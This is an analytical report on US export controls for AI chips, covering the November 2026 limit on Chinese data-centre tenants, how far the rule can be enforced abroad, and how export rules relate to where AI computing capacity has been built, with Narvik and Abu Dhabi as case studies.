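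SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm whose findings AIAIAI.FYI summarises, expects Chinese companies to train models in China and run them overseas. This makes sense even though the rule covers both activities, because training a large model needs thousands of closely connected chips, while a company can answer users' questions from many small, separate sites, each below the limit.

### What an operator has to check

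A Norwegian company can import 10,000 B300s without a US licence. But it would need one to rent 500 of them to Alibaba's Dutch subsidiary, because those chips have a total TPP of 27 million. This applies even though the chips, the operator and the customer are all in Wassenaar countries. The company could rent the subsidiary 200 chips, with a total TPP of 10.8 million, without a licence.

The operator therefore has to find out who ultimately owns each customer, which can be hard. Baker McKenzie points out that BIS has never made clear whether a company can have more than one "ultimate parent company", so a joint venture owned equally by a Chinese and a Saudi company may or may not be covered. A start-up that has moved its headquarters from Shanghai to Singapore and has no Chinese parent appears to fall outside the definition, though BIS also expects operators to look for indirect ownership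 and control by people in China.

Resellers need the same attention because their customers count too. A careful operator would ask a reseller to identify its large users and report changes of ownership, and would set a technical limit on how many chips each can access.

It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of them together. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers in one place to computing power for "companies" and in another to computing power for "an entity". If four unrelated Chinese customers use 100 B300s each, each is below the limit, but together they reach 21.6 million TPP. An operator would be wise to use the total.

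### Why the tenant now matters more than the site

Moving a data centre from Malaysia to Norway doesn't help an operator serve large Chinese customers, because section 744.24 applies in both places. The section doesn't appear to cover data centres in the United States, because delivering a chip there is not an export. Chinese developers could therefore end up using American data centres, which would be a strange result, although the US government can at least inspect those.

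Changing the tenant helps much more. The licence requirement seems to apply to chips going to a data centre with a large Chinese customer, not only to the chips that customer will use, so one such tenant could mean the operator needs a BIS licence for its whole next order. AI chips shipped to Malaysia and four other countries now need licences, but an American tenant may also exempt the shipment. Both rules give operators in those countries a reason to prefer American customers.

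*B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) quotes the head of Liquid Compute, which publishes the price index, as saying that Asian data centres are "trying to broker it into the US". Rents for a B300 fell by 7% between the end of October and 24 November. That is a modest drop if Chinese customers dominated the market, but many existing contracts can run until February. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, and says banks have put related loans on hold. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) describes the risk to Malaysian projects planned around Chinese demand.

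Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider keeping computing power for Chinese customers separate from the rest, which could let them serve both Chinese and other customers. But separate networks and spare capacity cost money, and a company might decide that a few Chinese contracts aren't worth the expense.

### Is the limit in the right place?

Garcia Herrero objects that the threshold is so low that it covers almost any AI data centre. This is a fair description, since 28 servers of B300s exceed it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it chose a level of computing power that can train or run advanced models, which could help with weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. DeepSeek-V3 gives this some support, because it is a strong model trained on a cluster with less than three times the threshold's computing power. But chips improve quickly, so a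 fixed threshold will cover ever smaller installations unless BIS raises it, as Wassenaar members have repeatedly done for computers.

The rule on linked data centres can be criticised as both too strict and too lenient. Large cloud companies connect most of their sites, so BIS could treat dozens of data centres as one and allow all of them together only 222 B300s for Chinese customers. Without such a rule, however, an operator could divide a building in two and double the allowance. Even with the rule, a Chinese company can rent 222 B300s from each of ten unrelated operators, which would be awkward for training models but work well for running them.

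Shortly before the rule came out, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, written for SemiAnalysis, supported some restrictions on China but argued that badly designed ones damage American interests. They also expected Congress to act, since the House had already passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote access. Section 744.24 relies on BIS's older power over the movement and use of goods, so operators would have more grounds to challenge the rule in court until the bill becomes law.

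### Were the earlier rentals legal?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and the industry may disagree about rentals that began before November. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", since chips "for" Chinese companies already needed a licence. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

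Much probably depends on how the word "for" is interpreted. If a Malaysian company bought 10,000 chips to rent all of them to Alibaba, BIS could argue that the chips were for Alibaba from the start. The operator could reply that it owned and ran them, and that BIS had held since 2009 that cloud computing was not an export. That reply seems stronger if the operator served many customers than if it bought the chips at one Chinese company's request.

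In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said that its guidance did not require "bona fide operators" to stop using their chips, "until further notice", if their activities otherwise complied with US export law. But Holland & Knight (2026) notes that BIS did not define "bona fide operators". An operator that applies for a licence before February also has to tell BIS about its activities so far, which it may hesitate to do if BIS might call them violations.

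### Can BIS enforce the rule abroad?

BIS depends on data centre operators to check their customers, and on other governments to let its officials inspect data centres in places like Johor. A smuggled chip has to pass through customs, but a Chinese customer can open an account through a company in another country and use the chips from anywhere.

BIS's main answer is to threaten the supply of future chips. Operators need new ones every few years, and BIS can cut them off or penalise a country that tolerates evasion. This has had some effect in Malaysia, which now advises its operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on US blacklists, including Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). The advice is much narrower than section 744.24, which covers every Chinese company above the limit.

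The threat works best on large operators with a business to protect. A company set up to serve one Chinese customer for two years may not care whether it can order more chips. If an operator has a subsidiary in China, the Chinese government can now forbid that subsidiary from complying with foreign rules of this kind. Stricter control of rentals could also make smuggling more attractive. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have already ended up in China, and rules on remote access cannot cover those chips.

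## Where has AI computing capacity been built, and how much do export controls explain?

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 went there, about 10% went to China, and the remaining 18% went to all other countries. Export controls probably explain much of China's small share, and large projects in the Gulf could not go ahead without American approval. But most places with little AI capacity could buy chips without a US licence. Builders there have mainly lacked electricity, grid connections or customers.

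### What the counts measure

No government publishes a full count of AI chips by country, so even official publications use data from Epoch AI. A Federal Reserve staff note (2026), for example, uses Epoch AI's data on clusters and treats the figures for China as lower bounds. Epoch AI counts in four ways, all of them incomplete.

| What Epoch AI counts | Result | What the count can miss |
|---|---|---|
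| Chips by country, mainly from customs records | 72% in the US and about 10% in China since 2022 | Chips that later move on without a record |
| Large clusters by country | About 75% in the US and 14% in China in 2025 | Clusters that their owners keep quiet |
| Chips by owner | Five US companies owned 71% at the end of 2025 | Where the chips are and who uses them |
| Individual sites | 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts for computing equipment | Most small sites and many Chinese ones |

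The customs method works because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article on the same data, reports that the US accounted for 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026, so the American lead is growing. China has about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

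Customs records show where someone declared a server, which may not be where it ended up. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Another Epoch AI estimate puts smuggled chips at roughly a third of China's computing power, with a very wide range. That estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

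Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 63% of AI computing capacity in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's calculations from company disclosures and analysts' estimates. These figures count chips by owner, regardless of where they are or who uses them, so Microsoft's chips in Norway and those it rents to OpenAI all count as Microsoft's. Most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use.

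For individual sites, Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans in satellite images. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment gives a fair idea of how much power the chips can draw. The method works less well where the cooling equipment is indoors, and it can overstate current use because a company may install cooling before it has all its chips. In September, the 86 sites in Epoch AI's database held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to *AI data centers*.

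The five largest sites in Epoch AI's database are all American. The largest is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1,246 megawatts (MW) for computing equipment, followed by Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 MW. Together the five have about 28% of the power capacity at all 99 sites. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing power.

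### Who runs the data centres outside the United States?

A government can influence how a chip in another country is used if the company running it is subject to that government's courts. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines this for 775 data-centre projects outside the United States.

The researchers first asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. If the answer was unclear, they searched Google and trade databases. They checked every entry by hand and found projects in 123 countries, announced up to the third quarter of 2024. The wording of the question probably favoured government-backed projects over ordinary commercial ones.

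Few of the projects disclosed how many chips they had, so the researchers used reported investment, $360 billion in all, as a stand-in for computing power. This method assumes that a dollar buys the same amount of computing everywhere, and it gives a planned data centre the same weight as a working one of equal cost.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
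|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Other domestic company | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

US companies run relatively few of the projects but many of the expensive ones. They account for about 75% of the investment in projects with a known operator. Their share of all investment could be anywhere from 48% to 84%, depending on who runs the rest. The study also puts the share run by foreign companies at about 53%, which seems to be the sum of the American and Chinese shares. But most of the Chinese companies' investment is in China, where they aren't foreign, and leaving that out gives about 49%.

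The researchers then estimate how much of the world's computing power the US government could reach through its own territory or its own companies. They start with a figure of 54% for capacity inside the United States and add the American-run share of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

The 54% comes from a count of very large data centres of all kinds, many of which do little AI work. Epoch AI's customs figures suit the question better. If 72% of AI computing power is in the United States, 18% is outside the United States and China, and US companies run 56% of that 18%, then about 82% is either in the United States or run by US companies abroad. This estimate is also rough because it combines two datasets from different years.

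Who operates a data centre matters most for export controls once the chips have arrived. BIS can do little to a foreign company that already has its chips except threaten to block its next order. But the US government could require an American operator to keep records of its customers or stop serving one of them, wherever the chips are. US law already requires American cloud companies to hand over certain data stored abroad.

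None of this amounts to control, because the host government can inspect the building, tax it and cut off its power, and may forbid what the US government orders. Liu and Turobov (2026) argue in *AI supply chain country report* that, across the whole supply chain, a government doesn't gain control just by hosting an activity or being home to the company behind it. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate such claims with host countries. Many of those countries built data centres at home to escape foreign influence, and hiring Microsoft or Amazon to run them partly defeats that purpose.

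### Ten places compared

For each place, the table lists one of the largest AI sites with a published size. Apart from the Emirati figure, the capacity figures come from developers' announcements, which mix working, unfinished and planned capacity. The figures are good enough to compare orders of magnitude but not to rank countries.

| Place | In Wassenaar? | US licence for a local buyer? | AI site | Megawatts | Operator |
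|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Yes | No | Narvik | 230 planned | Nscale |
| United Kingdom | Yes | No | Loughton | 50 planned | Nscale, for Microsoft |
| France | Yes | No | Bruyères-le-Châtel | 44 | Mistral AI |
| Japan | Yes | No | Sakai | 150 planned | SoftBank |
| South Korea | Yes | No | Ulsan | 100 planned | Amazon and SK |
| India | Yes | No | Jamnagar | 120 in first stage | Reliance |
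| Taiwan | No | No | Kaohsiung | 27 in first stage | Foxconn |
| United Arab Emirates | No | Depends on the buyer | Abu Dhabi | 200 built, not yet operating | OpenAI and Oracle planned |
| Saudi Arabia | No | Yes | Riyadh and Dammam | Up to 100 each in first stage | Humain |
| Malaysia | No | Yes, since November 2026 | Kulai, Johor | 100 planned for AI | YTL |

Much more capacity is planned in several of these places. Abu Dhabi's campus is meant to reach 5,000 MW, and Reliance has talked of 3,000 MW at Jamnagar. Malaysia also has two DayOne sites in Johor that are large enough for Epoch AI to track. DayOne is a Singaporean company.

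### Does capacity follow Wassenaar membership?

Outside the United States, Wassenaar membership doesn't match where AI computing capacity has been built. The smallest and second-largest sites in the table are both outside Wassenaar. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, put the whole EU at under 5% of the world's high-performance AI computing power, although 26 of its 27 countries are members. It also found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seemed to have less computing power than New Carlisle alone. South Korea, Italy and Australia, all members, had no publicly known large AI cluster in operation.

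India joined the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017, but the rush to build AI data centres there came years later, when demand for AI rose everywhere. The delay is unsurprising, since membership gives no right to import chips.

US licence status explains the pattern only slightly better. Taiwan needs no US licence and makes most of the chips, yet its site is the smallest in the table. The UAE had to negotiate for its chips and has built far more. Electricity is a more likely reason for Taiwan's small capacity. Taiwan closed its last nuclear reactor in May 2025, and its state power company had already stopped approving large data centres in the north of the island.

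### Did builders change their plans when US rules changed?

Under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, India's basic cap would have been about 14,600 B300s over three years. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, ran about 100,000 chips of a similar kind on a little over 200 MW, or roughly 2 kW per chip. At that rate, 14,600 B300s would fill a data centre of about 29 MW. Yet later the same month, Bloomberg reported Reliance's plan for a data centre in Jamnagar about a hundred times that size. Reliance may have expected the rule to change, or an American cloud company to supply chips under its own allowance.

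Companies said that the AI diffusion rule would hurt them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned in February 2025 that customers in capped countries such as Switzerland, Poland and India feared running short of American chips and might look elsewhere. Microsoft wanted the rule relaxed, so his warning was partly lobbying. The administration dropped the rule after four months, too soon for any effect to show up in data centres, which take two years to build.

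The announcements of May 2025 look much more like a response to US policy. On 13 May, the day the administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, Nvidia announced a sale to Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. Two days later the American and Emirati presidents unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus. Sales to both countries still needed licences under the 2023 rule, but the US government had become willing to approve very large ones.

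The November 2026 rules are three weeks old, so it is too early to judge them. So far, the visible reaction has been stalled contracts and loans for Asian data centres with Chinese customers. The limit on Chinese tenants therefore seems a more likely cause than the new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries.

Malaysia's earlier growth is more informative. From October 2023, Saudi companies needed a US licence for AI chips and Malaysian companies did not, and during that time Johor became one of the busiest places in the world to build data centres. The controls probably helped, partly because Chinese companies that could not import the best chips rented them in Johor instead. Johor also had land and power just across the water from Singapore, which had stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022. With no licence requirement, Malaysia would have attracted builders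 even without Chinese customers, though probably fewer.

### What builders are looking for

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100 MW data centre in ten countries. It estimates the project's value over twelve years from expected revenue, taxes, the time until the chips start working, and the cost of chips, buildings and electricity. In the United States the project is worth about $10 billion. The table shows how much of that value the owner would lose if a single factor changed.

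| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, mostly passed on to the buyer | $172 million |

Delay is expensive because chips lose value quickly and the income from them arrives later. Much of the delay comes from waiting for a grid connection. The reported waits in the study are ten years in the Netherlands, seven in Germany, five to seven in Britain and less than three in Malaysia. Builders can shorten the wait by installing gas turbines on site, as many American projects do. After approval, a typical project takes 22 months to start working in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These are averages from a small number of projects, and they leave out the time spent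 finding a site and getting the first permits.

The exact dollar figures deserve some caution because the model assumes that a GB200 earns $10 an hour. If that is for a single processor, as the model's total revenue suggests, it is well above the $7.19 an hour that a newer B300 rented for in late November. At lower rental prices, a delay would cost less and the price of electricity would matter more, as the researchers say.

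The model does not include export licences among its costs, but it can still be used to estimate roughly what a licence is worth. If a slow licensing decision left finished buildings empty for six months, the owner would lose about as much as it would from losing its state tax incentives. If officials decided early in construction, the owner might lose almost nothing, because the chips arrive last. A refusal would be much worse than a delay, because a data centre without chips earns nothing.

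*Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank paper (Lokshin 2026), models 85 countries and finds that the cost of producing AI computing power differs by only 12–20% between them. Hardware makes up about 90% of the cost, and everyone pays roughly the same for it. Raising a company's cost of capital by ten percentage points adds about $0.29 per chip-hour, around four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest countries. In the model, buyers in rich countries also demand a discount from suppliers they don't trust, which removes nearly all of the developing countries' potential exports.

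Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest producer in Lokshin's analysis, but it has only 5 MW of data centres and almost no foreign investment in them. Lokshin attributes this to weak institutions and a lack of trust. But Kyrgyzstan is also in Country Group D:1, so a local company needs a US licence for AI chips, and this alone could deter an investor. Armenia is in the same group and obtained US approval for a 50,000-chip project, so the licence requirement evidently does not prevent a project that the US government supports.

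The effect of data laws on where computing capacity is built is harder to judge. These laws give companies a reason to keep some computing near their customers, and India and the EU both present domestic data centres as a matter of sovereignty. This reason to stay local is stronger for running models on personal or government data than for training them, which a company can do almost anywhere it has the right to use the data. Richardson and colleagues collected more than a thousand quotations about the motives and difficulties of projects, but they have not measured how often data law decided the location.

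The researchers recorded setbacks, such as delays, cancellations and trouble finding customers, in 12% of projects. The rate was 36% in Russia, 30% in Malaysia, 27% in Ireland and 25% in both France and the Netherlands. The causes included shortages of chips, money, power and staff. But US licensing didn't apply to Ireland, France, the Netherlands or Malaysia when the data was collected, so it can't explain the high rates there. In the Netherlands, the usual problem was environmental rules.

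Demand also affects where capacity is built. The European think tank interface points out that most leading AI developers are in the United States and drive construction there, while Europe has too few of them to fill the huge clusters the EU wants. The European Commission's programme for AI "gigafactories" had drawn 76 expressions of interest by June 2025. A year later nobody had started building one, although all the respondents could have bought Nvidia chips without a US licence.

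### Narvik: a site that needed no licence

OpenAI announced in July 2025 that it would use a new data centre near Narvik, in the far north of Norway. Nscale, a British cloud company, and Aker, a Norwegian industrial group, planned to start with 230 MW and to install 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. In September 2025 Microsoft agreed to rent capacity there for about $6.2 billion over five years.

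The attraction was power. Aker already had a site with 230 MW reserved on the grid, so the partners could avoid the wait for a grid connection that delays projects in Germany or Britain. Northern Norway produces more hydropower than it uses and has limited capacity to send the surplus south, which keeps prices among the lowest in Europe. The climate also makes cooling cheap. Norway applies the EU's data protection law through the European Economic Area, so EU customers face few extra legal obstacles to using a data centre there.

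Changes in US chip rules have hardly affected the project, because Norway has had easy access to chips throughout. Even the limit on Chinese tenants poses little risk, because Microsoft is a customer.

The Diffusion Rule could have affected the partners if they had chosen Poland, which is also in Wassenaar and, unlike Norway, in the EU. Poland had the same basic cap as India, enough for about 29 MW of B300s, so a company wanting 230 MW there would have needed special approval or an American partner with its own allowance. The rule would therefore have pushed large projects from one Wassenaar country to another.

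At Narvik, several governments can also have authority over one data centre. The site is in Norway, its operator, Nscale, is British, and a main customer, Microsoft, is American. Norway decides on land and power. The United States can give orders to Microsoft and stop Nscale from reselling the chips to a restricted buyer.

### Abu Dhabi: a site that needed a political agreement

The Abu Dhabi campus needed American consent to go ahead. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 5-gigawatt campus, starting with a one-gigawatt data centre, under a new technology agreement between the two governments. G42, the Emirati AI company, leads construction with American partners. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE.

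The United States approved the chips in stages. Microsoft received licences for its own data centres in the UAE in September 2025. In November, six months after the presidents' ceremony, the Commerce Department let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. At 2 kilowatts each, those chips would use about 70 MW, roughly a third of the campus's first 200 MW. The United States allowed much larger purchases in July 2026, after the UAE had helped in the US war with Iran, according to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

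None of this seems to have delayed construction much. On 8 December 2026, almost 19 months after the ceremony, Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the first two buildings, which are meant to provide 200 MW, were complete. Khazna, the G42 company developing the site, is now testing the equipment before customers use it, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. G42 had expected this stage to be operating in 2026, so it may be slightly late, but its timing is still close to the 22 months that Phillips-Robins and colleagues give as typical for the UAE.

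The UAE had other advantages besides chips. Its officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first, whereas an American developer has to deal with several utilities, regulators and landowners. Even so, the campus at full size could need power equal to as much as a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

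The UAE also has money to invest. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that Gulf funds were discussing joining a $20–30 billion financing round while OpenAI signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government and energy companies. The White House said that, under the 2025 agreement, the UAE would also pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. An American company might therefore build in Abu Dhabi partly to please an investor, and the US government might approve the chip exports partly to get the investment.

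Since early 2026 the war has probably threatened the project more than licensing has. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank the UAE first of their ten countries in normal conditions, about 3.5% ahead of the United States. They model a short war as a six-month delay with higher shipping and insurance costs, which puts the UAE 1.7% behind the United States. A long war puts it 7.8% behind, in sixth place. Iran has publicly threatened Stargate UAE. In September, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cited a Reuters report that the government would replace the single campus with smaller, fortified sites around the country. But Khazna says it is preparing the next phase at the original site, so the two plans may have been combined.

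The Abu Dhabi project therefore needed American approval, which was irrelevant to the one in Narvik. Both also had a large supply of power ready early, and neither would have been attractive without it.

### How much of the pattern is due to controls?

Export controls explain more about computing capacity in China than anywhere else. China generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues think it has enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make. Its government has spent heavily on chips for more than a decade, but the country still lacks advanced processors. Many European countries, by contrast, can buy chips freely but face long waits to connect to the grid.

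Export controls don't fully explain even China's share of AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, so they would probably have bought fewer chips even without controls. The Chinese government has also held back imports that the US government had approved. China's share without controls is uncertain, but it would very likely be well above 10%.

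For other countries, a worldwide chip shortage makes the effect of licences hard to see. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes chip production as a binding limit on new AI capacity in 2026. When Nvidia can't supply everyone, a small buyer in Vietnam may wait because of its licence application or because Microsoft ordered first. If production catches up with demand, licences may start to matter in places where they now seem unimportant.

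None of the data include projects that were never announced. A developer who expects to be refused a licence may never buy the land. Licence applications would give some idea of how often this happens, but BIS normally keeps them confidential. Comparing countries can't isolate the effect of the controls either, because the United States tends to exempt its allies, and allies also tend to have other advantages, such as deep capital markets, enforceable contracts and customers who trust them.

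Johor may provide a better test of the effect of export controls in 2027. American companies can still bring AI chips there without a licence, while Malaysian companies need one, and both use the same grid under the same data laws. If the American sites keep growing and the Malaysian ones stall, licensing will be a likely cause, though researchers would have to separate out the Malaysian companies that depended on Chinese tenants.
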